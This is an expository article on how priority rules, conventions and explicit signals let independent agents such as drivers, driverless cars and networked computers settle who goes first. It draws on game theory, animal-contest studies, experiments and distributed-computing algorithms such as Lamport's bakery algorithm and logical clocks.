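# Priority rules and shared expectations as coordination devices for autonomous agents, compared with explicit signals

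## What problem do priority rules and signals solve?

Priority rules and signals are two ways for independent agents to settle who goes first when they want the same space or resource. The usual example is two vehicles that reach a crossing at the same moment on different roads, but two ships on converging courses or two robots at a doorway face the same problem. A priority rule is a convention or law that uses an observable fact, such as order of arrival, to decide who goes first. A signal is a message about who goes first, such as a wave, a lamp or a radio call. Philosophers and economists have studied coordination with and without messages since the 1960s, mostly through game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Traffic researchers have long studied the problem separately, and their work has become more urgent with driverless cars, which have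 no driver to wave to other road users.

Only some encounters on the road raise the coordination problem. *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) reserves the word "interaction" for situations where at least two road users seem to be adjusting to the possibility that both intend to occupy the same space at the same time. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022) points out that two drivers at a traffic light usually fall outside that definition, because one passes on green while the other waits at red, and neither has to think about the other. Shared spaces are the opposite extreme because they have no explicit traffic regulations. *Modeling Interactions of Multimodal Road Users in Shared Spaces* (2021) uses video of one in Hamburg, where road users have to negotiate priority among themselves.

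### The crossing game

Drivers A and B meet at a crossing with no light. They choose Go or Wait at the same time, so neither knows the other's choice. If one goes and the other waits, the one who goes gets 2 and the one who waits gets 1 for crossing later. If both wait, neither crosses and each gets 0. If both go, they crash and each gets −10. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order matters, as does the fact that a crash is far worse than a delay. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

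| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| **A waits** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

This crossing game has two stable outcomes, one where A goes and B waits, and one where B goes and A waits. In the first, A would drop from 2 to 0 by waiting instead, and B would drop from 1 to −10 by going. Neither gains by changing its move alone, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. The same holds for the second outcome, with the roles reversed.

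Each driver would rather have the 2, but their interests mostly align. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis calls an outcome a coordination equilibrium if no agent would have been better off had any one agent, themselves included, acted differently. One driver going while the other waits is such an outcome. The waiting driver wants the other to go, because if both waited, the waiting driver would get 0 instead of 1. By contrast, in Chicken, also known as Hawk-Dove, the one who backs down would have preferred the other to back down too. Hawk-Dove has no coordination equilibrium, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) notes.

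Good will alone doesn't solve the problem, even with so much common interest. If both drivers are perfectly unselfish, so that each counts only the other's payoff, the game still has the same two stable outcomes. The only change is that each driver now hopes to be the one who waits, so both can wait indefinitely, each insisting that the other go first.

Reasoning about each other doesn't help the drivers much either. If nothing distinguishes them, any argument that A should go is equally an argument that B should. A lesser difficulty is that to predict B, A has to work out what B expects A to do, which depends on what B thinks A expects of B, and so on. Lewis describes this nested reasoning in detail and remarks that people rarely hold expectations beyond about the fourth level.

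### With neither rule nor signal

How badly do they do? Let *p* be the probability that the other driver waits. Going then pays 2*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which comes to 12*p* − 10. Waiting pays nothing if the other waits and 1 if the other goes, so 1 − *p* on average. Going is the better choice when

12*p* − 10 > 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* > 11/13, or about 85%.

This figure is the reliance threshold. A driver should go only if they are at least this sure that the other driver will wait, so a driver who thinks the other is 80% likely to wait should not go.

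The same number determines what two indistinguishable drivers will do. They cannot both always go, since they would crash, or both always wait, since either would then gain by going. They must therefore randomise, and a driver is willing to do so only when going and waiting have the same expected payoff, which requires the other to wait with probability 11/13. So in the symmetric equilibrium each driver goes with probability 2/13, or about 15%. Both wait in 72% of encounters and they collide in 2.4%. One goes while the other waits, as both wanted, in only the remaining 26%.

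Each driver earns 2/13 on average, about 0.15. If they reliably took turns going first, each would average 1.5, roughly ten times as much. The 2.4% crash rate also understates the risk, because in most encounters both cars stop and still have to get across. If the pair keeps trying with the same odds until at least one moves, one encounter in twelve ends in a crash.

The size of the crash drives these results. If a collision costs *c* instead of 10, the threshold becomes (1 + *c*)/(3 + *c*), and the rest follows:

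| Cost of a crash | Reliance threshold | Both wait | Both go | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 11% | 44% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 85% | 72% | 2.4% | 0.15 |
| 100 | 98% | 96% | 0.04% | 0.02 |

The top row has the same payoffs as a problem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a phone call is cut off and each party would rather the other paid to call back. A one-in-three chance that the other will give in makes it reasonable to hold out for the better role in the phone problem, but reckless on the road. As the stakes rise, drivers with nothing to guide them crash less often but stand still more often, and their average payoff falls towards zero.

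Lewis illustrates the general point with a game in which an agent gains 3 if an attempt succeeds and loses 26 if it fails. The threshold is 90%, so an agent who is 80% confident that the other will do its part should still play safe. Markkula and colleagues cite crash research that found one driver's assumption that the other would yield was a key contributing factor in fatal intersection crashes. In the game's terms, those drivers put *p* above the threshold when it should have been below.

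### Conventions

The drivers need something that makes A confident that B will wait and B confident that A will go. A coin toss that both could see would work, and so does a traffic light. Game theorists call such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium if neither driver gains by departing from it while the other keeps to it. Ordinary facts can also give the drivers this confidence.

For years, the telephone system in Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, cut off every local call after three minutes without warning. If both people rang back, they blocked each other, and if neither did, the conversation was over. Residents soon fell into a pattern in which the original caller rang back and the other person waited. A pattern in which the called party rang back, or the older of the two, would have worked nearly as well. The pattern worked because both people knew which one of them had placed the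 call. Two people who had to do different things could therefore follow the same instruction, "call back if and only if you were the caller." The rule "first to arrive goes first" does the same for two drivers.

This pattern is a convention, a regular pattern of behaviour that each agent prefers to follow provided the others do. Lewis begins with three conditions on a recurring situation. Everyone conforms to the pattern; everyone expects everyone else to conform; and everyone prefers to conform on condition that the others do, because the situation is a coordination problem and general conformity solves it. The finished definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, also requires a possible alternative that people would have followed just as willingly had the others done so. (Lewis later softened "everyone" to "almost everyone".)

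Priority rules easily meet the requirement that an alternative exist. In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017) give simulated cars a junction game much like this one, in which "give way to the right" and "give way to the left" are mirror images and the payoffs favour neither. Their payoffs are milder than the ones here. A car that stops gets 0.7 whatever the other does, a car that goes unopposed gets 1, and a car that collides gets 0, so the reliance threshold is only 70%.

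A rule can be backed by law and still be a convention in Lewis's sense. The highway patrol will punish an American who drives on the left, but a driver who expected all oncoming drivers to keep left would do the same, regardless of the patrol.

Lewis's final definition also requires the pattern to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge. Two local drivers at a familiar stop sign come close to having common knowledge of the rule. If one of the cars has foreign plates, both drivers may still know the rule, but the local may doubt that the visitor knows it. The rule is then no longer common knowledge between them, and the local may hesitate.

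Whether a convention needs infinitely many levels of expectation is disputed. Philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's *The Rules We Live By* (2006) argues that an established convention can persist on first-order expectations alone, meaning beliefs about what others will do. The crossing game partly supports this, since A's calculation uses only the probability that B will wait. The higher levels matter because they affect that probability. B is more likely to wait if B expects A to go, and B will expect that only if B thinks A knows the rule.

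### Two kinds of expectation

Bicchieri distinguishes two beliefs that people often mix up when they talk about "expecting" others to stop. An empirical expectation is a belief about what others will do. A driver on a main road has one after watching cars stop at the side road every day for years. A normative expectation is a belief that others think one ought to follow the rule, and may object or punish if one does not. The driver on the side road has one because he knows that drivers on the main road think he should stop at the stop sign, and that some of them will honk if he doesn't.

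"Ought" can express either prudence or obligation. Someone who says that people ought to drive on the right may mean only that they will get killed otherwise. Bicchieri treats that as prudential advice and reserves the term "normative expectation" for obligations. Traffic rules tend to acquire both senses, because a driver who breaks one endangers other people, who then blame the driver. *Social rules for agent systems* (Mellema, Jensen and Dignum, 2020) describes a less dangerous case, walking on the pavement. People keep right at first out of habit, then to avoid bumping into each other, and eventually because it seems proper, so that someone might do it even on an empty street.

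Only the empirical expectation enters directly into the calculation that yields 11/13. A normative expectation affects B's incentives. If B expects to be blamed for going out of turn, going is worth less to B, so A has more reason to think B will wait.

### Where the expectations come from

Such beliefs can also arise without rules. Thomas Schelling, the economist whose work Lewis built on, experimented with people who had to coordinate without communicating. He found that they often did much better than chance by choosing whatever stood out, which is called a focal point. Villatoro, Sen and Sabater-Mir, in *Of Social Norms and Sanctioning*, give the example of two visitors to Paris who have to meet but have no way to agree on a place. They might think of the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre pyramid or the Arc de Triomphe, and because more than one place stands out, they could still choose different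 ones.

Two drivers who meet at a crossing fail to coordinate if both go or both wait, so they need something salient that favours one of them. Past cases often supply it. Lewis treats precedent as one kind of salience, in which an outcome stands out because it happened last time. But precedents can be ambiguous. Suppose a van went ahead of a bicycle yesterday, and the van had arrived first, came from the right and was bigger. Today the bicycle arrives first, from the left. Yesterday's case doesn't settle whether priority goes to early arrivals, vehicles from the right or large vehicles. A long run of varied cases would narrow the possibilities, and a written rule removes the doubt at once by fixing which fact counts.

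Drivers also learn from what the other vehicle is doing. Slowing down is an implicit signal, meaning ordinary movement that others read as showing intention. A wave or a flash of the headlights is an explicit signal, an act whose purpose is to tell another agent something. Markkula and colleagues observe that researchers have not settled on one boundary between the two. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) treats a signal as implicit if the behaviour affects one's own movement. This is easy to observe, but it counts edging forward as implicit even when the driver does it purely to claim the turn.

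Rules and messages do the same job for a driver deciding whether to go, though they may be alternatives for an engineer choosing what to build into a vehicle. Lewis says that explicit agreement, too, produces coordination by producing mutual expectations, and that it does so especially well because each party sees the other take the message in. A stop sign on the side road and a wave from B, the driver waiting there, both give A a reason to believe that B will stay put, and either is enough if it raises A's confidence above 85%. Schumann, Engström and colleagues apply the idea in a computer model of two drivers in conflict over the same space, which treats implicit communication, normative expectations such as those attached to stop signs, and explicit communication as three complementary ways of reducing uncertainty.

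## How does a rule about who goes first settle a conflict?

Nothing distinguishes A from B in the crossing game, so neither can work out who should go. Their positions can distinguish them, because when two cars meet on crossing roads, exactly one has the other on its right. If drivers take position into account, the payoffs stay the same, but each driver can now follow one of four policies: always go, always wait, give way to cars on the right, or give way to cars on the left. Morales and colleagues give the simulated cars at their junction the same four policies. In their worked example, a quarter of the cars start with each policy, and policies with higher payoffs then spread while the others become less common.

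Suppose everyone else gives way to the right. A newcomer who is equally often on either side can expect these payoffs in the crossing game:

| Newcomer's policy | When on the right | When on the left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give way to the right | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Always wait | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always go | 2 | −10 | −4 |
| Give way to the left | 0 | −10 | −5 |

The newcomer does best by doing what everyone else does. If everyone else gave way to the left, the same table would hold with the sides swapped. So the best move is obvious once the drivers know which of the two rules is in use. Order of arrival or a stop sign on one of the roads would also work, provided each driver can tell whether to go first or give way.

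### Correlated equilibrium

The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, correlated equilibrium, in 1974 and developed it in 1987. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, explain it with a mediator who draws an outcome from a lottery. Everyone knows the odds, but each player learns only their own part of the outcome, as a recommendation. As with the coin toss, the lottery is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by ignoring their recommendation while the others follow theirs. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which one player's recommendation carries no information about the other's.

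In the crossing game, a lottery could recommend "A goes, B waits" half the time and "B goes, A waits" the other half. Both outcomes are stable, and each driver can infer the other's recommendation from their own, so neither gains by departing from it. Departing reduces a driver's payoff by 2 if the recommendation was "go" but by 11 if it was "wait".

The lottery can work even if it sometimes gives the wrong signals, as when a faulty traffic light shows green to both roads. A driver who sees green should still go if the other driver has red in at least 11/13 of such cases, which is the same reliance threshold as before. A driver who sees red should wait unless the chance that the other driver also has red is higher than 11/13.

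On the road, a traffic light or the cars' positions replace the mediator. In *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, Puelma Touzel splits a norm for using such cues into a prescription for one's own behaviour and a description of how the other agent should behave. Two colours and two actions allow four prescriptions and four descriptions, so there are sixteen possible norms, some of which make no sense. For example, "go on green" is a good policy for a driver who believes that others stop on red, but a terrible one if the driver believes that others always go.

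### What a rule needs

A priority rule needs a difference that both drivers can see and interpret the same way. It also has to cover the cases that come up, and enough people have to obey it.

The reliance threshold is about 15%. A driver with priority should still go as long as no more than that share of the drivers who should wait go anyway. The rule loses much of its value before violations reach that limit. At 10% violations, the average payoff from going with priority falls from 2 to 0.8. Drivers who give up their turn do less damage, since a driver who should wait has no reason to go until more than 85% of the drivers with priority do this.

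The common road rules meet these needs in different ways:

| Rule | What decides | What a driver has to know | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Order of arrival | When the other car arrived | Arrivals too close to call |
| Yield to the right | Position | Where the other car is | Oncoming cars; a car on every road |
| Two-way stop | Which road has the signs | Whether the other road has signs too | Two cars that both face a sign |
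| Four-way stop | Order of stopping, then usually position | Who stopped first | A car on every road at once |
| Traffic light | A timer or sensor | The colour of one's own lamp | Turns across oncoming traffic; power cuts |

If the first car to arrive goes first, a driver who was looking elsewhere may not know whose turn it is. A four-way stop reduces this problem by making every driver stop and look, but it delays every car and still needs a tie-break rule for cars that arrive together. Yielding to the car on the right is easier because its position remains visible, but when there is a car on each of four roads, every driver has someone on the right and should wait.

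Two-way stops and traffic lights depend most on drivers obeying them, because the drivers with priority pass at speed and may have no time to react to a violation. At a four-way stop, cars set off from a standstill, so a driver can usually brake if someone else goes out of turn. A driver at a two-way stop may also mistake it for a four-way stop and expect cars on the main road to halt.

A two-way stop is unequal, since drivers on the main road always get the payoff of 2, but it is stable. Even a driver who comes from the side road every day gets 1 each time, compared with 0.15 without a rule, and would do worse by pulling out in front of a car.

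### Owners and intruders

Nobody has to design such a rule, or even understand it. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) asked how natural selection would shape fights between animals. They looked for evolutionarily stable strategies. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once the whole population uses it, a rare mutant that behaves differently cannot spread.

In the simplest model, two animals compete for something worth *V*, and an injured animal loses *D*, which is more than *V*. If nothing distinguishes the animals, the stable strategy is to escalate with probability *V/D*, so some contests end in injury. If one animal discovered the resource and the other came late, and this affects neither their strength nor what they stand to gain, random escalation is no longer stable. One of two rules replaces it, either "fight if you discovered it, retreat if you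 came late" or the reverse. Under either rule an animal wins half its contests and never gets hurt. A mutant that always fights gains nothing extra in the winning role, and in the losing role it gets into fights worth (*V* − *D*)/2 on average, which is negative.

Biologists call the rule that favours the owner the bourgeois strategy. Maynard Smith and Parker argued that a difference between contestants could settle a contest even if it were irrelevant to strength or stakes, though they doubted that any real difference is completely irrelevant. They also showed that when owners have more to gain, the rule favouring owners and its opposite can both be stable, but a population that starts out ignoring ownership will evolve towards the one that favours owners.

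However, a priority rule works only if the one who yields still has something to lose by fighting. *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) gives the example of newly emerged honeybee queens, which fight to the death because at most one can inherit the colony. A queen that deferred to an earlier arrival would get nothing, whereas a driver who waits at a crossing still gets across.

For a while the speckled wood butterfly seemed a perfect example of the bourgeois strategy. In the summer of 1976, the zoologist Nick Davies watched males in a wood near Oxford defend patches of sunlight, where they look out for females. He told Sridhar (2018), in *Revisiting Davies 1978*, that he netted an owner, let another male settle in the patch, and then released the owner. The newcomer won every time, even after only a minute or two in possession. Owners that Davies released onto empty patches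 quickly took them back, so the netting had not simply put them off.

Later researchers suggested that the warmer male wins, and that the captives had cooled down in the net. But Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, manipulated contests in two populations and ruled out both body temperature and ownership as an arbitrary cue. They concluded that more aggressive males accumulate as residents, and that winning makes them more likely to win again. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* also reports that more active and exploratory males won more often. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, still considered residency the best predictor of the winner, because there was no strong evidence that size, temperature or energy reserves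 caused the result.

Field observations are the strongest evidence against the bourgeois reading. Leimar and McNamara cite cases in which owners left their patch voluntarily and returned to find another male there. The owners typically won the patch back, although the bourgeois strategy predicts that they would retreat. Davies now thinks he accepted the arbitrary rule as an explanation too quickly. He suspects that intruders gave up fast because patches were plentiful and another would soon fall vacant. The model shows that an arbitrary difference can settle a conflict, but the butterflies are no longer good evidence that this happens in practice.

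Davies also has a more general objection to the model. If "owner wins" can be stable, so can "intruder wins", but under that rule every new intruder would displace the last and nobody would keep the territory. "Last to arrive goes first" would cause the same problem at the crossing. It works for two cars, but on a busy road new arrivals would keep going ahead of a waiting driver, who might never get across. First-come priority avoids this because drivers only move up the order as they wait.

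The economist Robert Sugden, in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986), gives another reason why human conventions so often favour whoever was there first. A convention can spread only if people notice the pattern, and in almost any dispute over a thing they notice who possesses it, because this is usually clear. People can also extend the rule by analogy, so someone who respects a first claim to a seat will readily respect one to a parking space. Sugden later described a custom on the Yorkshire coast that let the first person onto a stretch of shore after high tide take the driftwood. That person marked piles of it with stones and others left them alone, so the villagers did not need a court to decide who owned the wood.

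### Do people play the roles they are given?

In theory, people should follow a recommendation if they expect others to. Duffy and Feltovich tested this on 192 subjects, mostly students, in a version of Chicken. If one player went and the other yielded, the one who went earned 9 points and the other earned 3. If both yielded, they earned 7 each, and if both went, they earned nothing. Subjects played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, against changing partners. The actions were labelled only X and Y. Subjects knew the odds behind each recommendation and that they were free to ignore it.

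Without recommendations, both players went in 16% of rounds and exactly one went in 50%. This is very close to what independent randomising predicts (16% and 48%). With recommendations, the results depended on the lottery:

| Lottery | What it recommended | Points each if all obeyed | Obeyed | Predicted if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nash" | Always one goes, one yields | 6 | 67% | 50% |
| "Good" | One goes 2/3 of the time, both yield 1/3 | 6.33 | 73% | 53% |
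| "Bad" | One goes 80% of the time, both go 20% | 4.8 | 54% | 48% |
| "Very good" | One goes 20% of the time, both yield 80% | 6.8 | 60% | 58% |

The "very good" lottery would have paid the most if subjects had followed it, but it is not a correlated equilibrium. A player told to yield knew that the other had probably been told to yield too, and could gain by going instead. Subjects learned to disregard the lottery's recommendations, which is evidence that they weren't just trying to please the experimenters. The result also means a rule cannot work if it relies only on everyone's generosity.

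The "bad" lottery is a correlated equilibrium, yet subjects mostly ignored it too. Duffy and Feltovich take this as a sign that people follow a rule only if it improves on what they could manage without one. But subjects may have ignored it simply because a player who received "go" stood to gain only a third of a point by obeying, even if the other player was certain to obey. One of the journal's referees also suggested that the odds in this treatment were harder to work with.

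The "Nash" lottery is the closest to a priority rule. With it, both players went in 11% of rounds instead of 16%, although average earnings rose too little to rule out chance. Subjects obeyed "yield" 78% of the time but "go" only 57%. Those who refused to go made a mistake, because going is the better choice in this game if the other player yields with a probability of at least 60%, and the others yielded well above that rate. At the crossing, however, a driver needs the other to yield with a probability of at least 85%, so 78% would not be enough.

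People may obey more when they lose more by disobeying. Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024), in *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, ran a similar game in which going made sense only if the other player was at least 75% likely to yield. If the other player obeyed, a player lost 9 points by disobeying "yield" and 3 by disobeying "go". With a lottery that always picked one player to go, the 48 subjects obeyed "yield" 88% of the time and "go" 69%. Bone and colleagues suggest that some players disobeyed "go" because they hoped that both would yield, which gave each player 14 points. Drivers have no such reason to hold back, since they get nothing if both wait.

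Players are also less likely to follow a recommendation when they doubt that the other player will. Duffy and Feltovich describe an earlier experiment by Cason and Sharma in which subjects followed recommendations about 80% of the time, and typically more often when they played against a computer program that always followed them.

Some groups settle into fixed roles without a mediator. In three of Duffy and Feltovich's sixteen sessions, play without recommendations drifted towards one group of players yielding to the other. *On the Empirical Relevance of Correlated Equilibrium* (Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues, 2022) also had subjects play Chicken without outside signals. In some treatments average play came close to one side going and the other yielding, while in others the players colluded.

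### Why pedestrians bump into each other

People on foot have no firm rule about which side to pass on, which is odd if conventions are so easy to sustain. Kuzmics (2014), in *Coordination with independent private values*, traces this to small preferences that others can't see. For example, a pedestrian may want to pass on the left because the shop she is heading for is on that side.

In the model, passing on the right is worth *u* to a pedestrian and passing on the left is worth 1 − *u*, where *u* lies between 0 and 1 and only that person knows it. If two pedestrians choose different sides, they bump into each other and get nothing. When everyone else passes on the right, even someone with a *u* of 0.01 should do so, because 0.01 is better than nothing. But if 2% of people pass on the left by mistake, anyone whose *u* is below 0.02 prefers the left. If 5% of people have a *u* that low, 5%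 will pass on the left, so everyone with a *u* below 0.05 will prefer the left too, and so on.

The rule unravels in this way whenever strong preferences for the left are common enough, that is, when more than 1% of people have a *u* below 0.01, more than 2% have one below 0.02, and so on for values near zero. If strong preferences for the right are equally common, "always pass on the left" unravels too. People then choose partly by preference, and they sometimes collide. When the preferences are symmetrical, one possible equilibrium has everyone passing on the side they like, so half of all encounters begin with a mismatch. At least one of the two firm rules would have been better on average, even though both unravel.

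Kuzmics shows that a law can sustain the rule. If anyone who was on the wrong side in a collision must pay a penalty *c*, everybody prefers the correct side as long as the share of people on the wrong side stays below *c*/(1 + *c*). For example, a penalty of 0.25, a quarter of the most that anyone can gain from an encounter, is enough if fewer than 20% of people are on the wrong side. Kuzmics suggests that walkers have no such law because bumping into someone does too little harm for anybody to press charges. He infers that drivers have one because they would sometimes be tempted to break an informal rule.

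That inference seems doubtful, because the risk of a serious crash deters drivers much as a penalty would. If a mismatch in Kuzmics's model gave both parties a payoff of -10 instead of 0, everyone would keep to the right until about 48% of the others were on the left. Drivers could therefore sustain a firm rule without a law, and for a long time they apparently did. Kuzmics himself quotes the economist Peyton Young, who observed that most European norms about the side of the road did not become traffic law until well into the nineteenth century.

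## What happens when agents arrive together or disagree about who was first?

"First to arrive goes first" works only if the agents agree about who arrived first. Suppose driverless car A reaches the crossing 0.2 seconds before driverless car B, and each estimates the gap with its own sensors. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, so each car has an 84% chance of reading the order correctly. Both are right in 71% of encounters. Both are wrong in 2.5%, which does no harm because B goes and A waits. But in 13% of encounters only A is right, so both claim priority, and in another 13% only B is right, so both defer.

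With a gap this short, following the rule is worse than having none. The average payoff is −0.24, compared with 0.15 for cars that randomise without a rule. A car that reads itself as first can be only 73% sure that the other will wait, well below the reliance threshold of 85%. A longer gap soon removes the problem:

| True gap | Each reads the order correctly | Both claim priority | Both defer | Average payoff |
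|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50% (a guess) | 25% | 25% | −1.75 |
| 0.1 s | 69% | 21% | 21% | −1.27 |
| 0.2 s | 84% | 13% | 13% | −0.24 |
| 0.4 s | 98% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 1.21 |
| 0.6 s | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.48 |

Very close arrivals may also be rare. If A is equally likely to arrive at any moment from five seconds before B to five seconds after, both cars claim priority in only 1.1% of encounters, and the average payoff is 1.35. Halving the measurement error would halve that rate.

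Traffic law avoids depending on such small differences. According to Denning's *Who Has the Right of Way?*, a fraction of a second does not decide the right of way in North Carolina. Two vehicles arrive at "approximately the same time" if the driver on the left should reasonably foresee a collision unless the other passes first, and the driver on the left must then yield. In Washington State, the first-come rule appears only in the driver guide, according to a column in the Kitsap Daily News. The statute requires a driver who has stopped to yield to any vehicle that is in the intersection or close enough to be an immediate hazard. Under Manitoba Public Insurance's *Driver's Handbook*, drivers roll slowly forward after stopping to show that they intend to go, so they can discover a conflicting claim while both cars are still moving slowly.

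A tie-break rule moves the borderline but doesn't remove it. Suppose arrivals within 0.3 seconds of each other count as a tie, and the car on the right goes first in a tie. The car on the left then has priority only if it arrives at least 0.3 seconds earlier. If it leads by exactly 0.3 seconds, each car has a 50% chance of measuring the lead as a tie, and both go in 25% of such encounters, as they did with a gap of zero. More cautious cars would crash less often but wait more. Suppose the car on the left goes first only if it measures its lead as above 0.5 seconds, and the car on the right gives way whenever it measures that lead as above 0.1 seconds. At a true lead of 0.3 seconds, both then go in 2.5% of encounters and both wait in 71%.

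### Four cars and nothing to tell them apart

When four cars reach a crossroads at the same time, one from each road, yielding to the right leaves each car waiting for the next, even if everyone measures arrival times perfectly. Computer scientists call this circular waiting a deadlock. If any one of the cars were missing, the car waiting for it could go. This deadlock can't happen at a T-junction, because the driver on one of its three roads has no road on the right.

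A cleverer rule would not help if it treated all four cars alike. Similarly, the computer scientist Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that no deterministic program (one that always does the same thing in the same situation) can guarantee that identical computers connected in a ring will choose exactly one leader. Itai and Rodeh retell her argument for a ring of four in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*. Computers on opposite sides of the ring are always in the same state, so if one decides that it is the leader, the one opposite does too. The program therefore either produces two leaders or never finishes.

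The lecture notes *Leader Election* prove that messages alone cannot break a tie among computers that start in the same state and act in step, in a ring of any size. In each round, the computers send and receive the same messages and do the same calculation, so they also end the round in the same state. Similarly, if four identical cars each signal the others to go first, they all receive the same signal and remain tied.

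Real cars are never identical, but the argument applies to any deterministic rule that ignores their differences. To break the tie, the cars need a difference that the rule uses, a source of randomness, or an outsider to decide for them.

### Identity numbers, random delays and arbiters

The simplest way to break a tie is by identity number. If every computer in the ring has a different number, the one with the highest can lead. Number plates could settle a four-way tie between drivers in the same way if the drivers could read and compare them, and aircraft collision-avoidance equipment does use identity numbers to break ties. But a fixed order is unfair because the same agents win every tie.

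Choosing at random is fairer. In Itai and Rodeh's simplest method, each of the *a* computers still in contention volunteers with probability 1/*a*. If exactly one volunteers, it becomes the leader. If several do, only they go on to the next round, and if none does, they all try again. A large ring needs about 2.44 rounds on average. Angluin's result does not rule out this method because the process could in theory go on forever.

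This method would be unsafe for four drivers if each drove off when they volunteered. Exactly one would go 42% of the time, none 32%, and two or more 26%. When a round fails, computers waste a few messages, but drivers could crash.

Computers on a shared cable can tolerate such failures. *Ethernet* (Metcalfe and Boggs, 1976) describes a network in which two stations that transmit at once garble each other's data. A station therefore listens first and waits if the cable is busy. If it still collides with another, both stop almost immediately, and each waits for a random time before trying again. The average wait doubles after each further collision, so stations try less often when the cable is crowded. Metcalfe and Boggs calculated that with 64 stations always waiting to send, the cable would still carry good data 98% of the time if each packet held 4,096 bits. With 48-bit packets the figure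 fell to 37%, because the stations spent most of their time contending for the cable. They also noted that a station could take over the cable by not lengthening its waits, and said that software in each station prohibited this.

Random delays can work at a crossing if they are long compared with the drivers' reaction time, because they then create the equivalent of a gap between arrivals that is usually long enough for both drivers to see. Suppose two drivers each wait for a random time of up to 10 seconds and need half a second to notice that the other has moved. They will both set off in about 10% of encounters. Doubling the maximum wait to 20 seconds roughly halves that risk, but the average time before anyone moves rises from 3.3 to 6.7 seconds.

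An arbiter can avoid both the gamble and the delay. *Unsignalized Intersection Management Strategy for Mixed Autonomy Traffic Streams* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proposes a roadside control unit that collects each vehicle's position, speed and route by radio and decides which vehicle has the right of way. Human drivers see its instructions on a screen. The design assumes that every vehicle has a radio, and it does not account for delays, lost messages or attacks. In some other schemes, the vehicles elect one vehicle as the arbiter, but identical vehicles would then face Angluin's problem again.

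### Tickets and logical clocks

Programs that share memory or files face the same problem when only one may use them at a time. (Language-model agents that work on the same files can use a lock file, which marks a file as taken.) In 1974 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport published a solution based on the numbered tickets that bakeries give their customers. A literal ticket machine would have to keep running forever, which the original statement of the problem ruled out, as Lamport recalls in *The Computer Science of Concurrency*. In the bakery algorithm each computer works out its own ticket instead:

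1. It raises a flag to show that it is choosing a number.
2. It reads everyone else's number, takes one more than the highest, and lowers the flag.
3. It checks the others one by one. It waits for any that is still choosing, and then for any that holds a lower number.
4. When nobody is ahead of it, it uses the resource, and then sets its number back to zero.

Two computers that choose at the same time can end up with the same number, in which case the one with the lower identity number goes first. The flag prevents both from going ahead at once. Without it, computer 1 might work out that its number is 1 but pause before writing it down. Computer 2 could then also take number 1, see no number from computer 1, and go ahead. When computer 1 finally wrote its number, it would win the tie and go ahead as well.

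A computer that gets its ticket before another starts choosing is certain to go first. If their choices overlap, the algorithm only has to give both computers the same answer about which goes first, without determining which really was first.

*Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) extended the idea to computers that communicate only by messages. One event "happened before" another if it came earlier on the same computer, if it was the sending of a message and the other was its receipt, or if a chain of such steps connects them. Lamport calls two events concurrent if no chain connects them. Neither could have affected the other, and the system gives no basis for saying which came first.

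A logical clock turns this partial order into a complete one. Each agent keeps a counter, raises it between events, and stamps every message with its current value. If B's counter is at 2 when a message stamped 5 arrives, B raises it to at least 6, so a cause always has a lower stamp than its effect. If two events have the same stamp, a preset order of the agents breaks the tie. Lamport notes that this order can rotate for fairness.

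Suppose cars A and B both use such clocks and each stamps its request to cross with a 5. Each sends its request to the other, queues both requests, and acknowledges the one it receives. A has the lower identity number, so both queues put A first. A may go once it has received a message from B with a later stamp, because then no earlier request from B can still be on its way. After crossing, A sends a release message, and B can go. With four cars, each crossing takes nine messages: three requests, three acknowledgements and three releases. The method stops working if one car falls silent, because the others cannot tell whether an earlier request from it is still on its way.

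A central scheduler that serves requests in the order it receives them may not serve them in the order they were made. Lamport gives the example of a computer that sends the scheduler a request and then messages a second computer, which sends its own request. If the second request arrives first, the scheduler serves it first. Logical clocks can also put requests in the wrong order when people communicate outside the system. Someone could make a request on one computer and then phone a friend, whose later request on another computer might get a lower timestamp.

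Lamport solves the phone-call problem with real clocks that differ by less than the shortest time a message could take. But crystal clocks typically drift by one part in a million, according to Lamport. That is almost 0.09 seconds a day, so two clocks drifting in opposite directions could be 0.17 seconds apart after a day, nearly as much as the sensor error in the two-car example. The clocks therefore need regular messages to keep them synchronized, and the agents still have to tell each other when they arrived.

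First-come priority among distant agents therefore requires communication. Two drivers at a crossing do not need messages because they see each other arrive. A rule that gives one road priority needs neither messages nor clocks, as long as everyone knows which road it is.

### Deadlocks, lost messages and false claims

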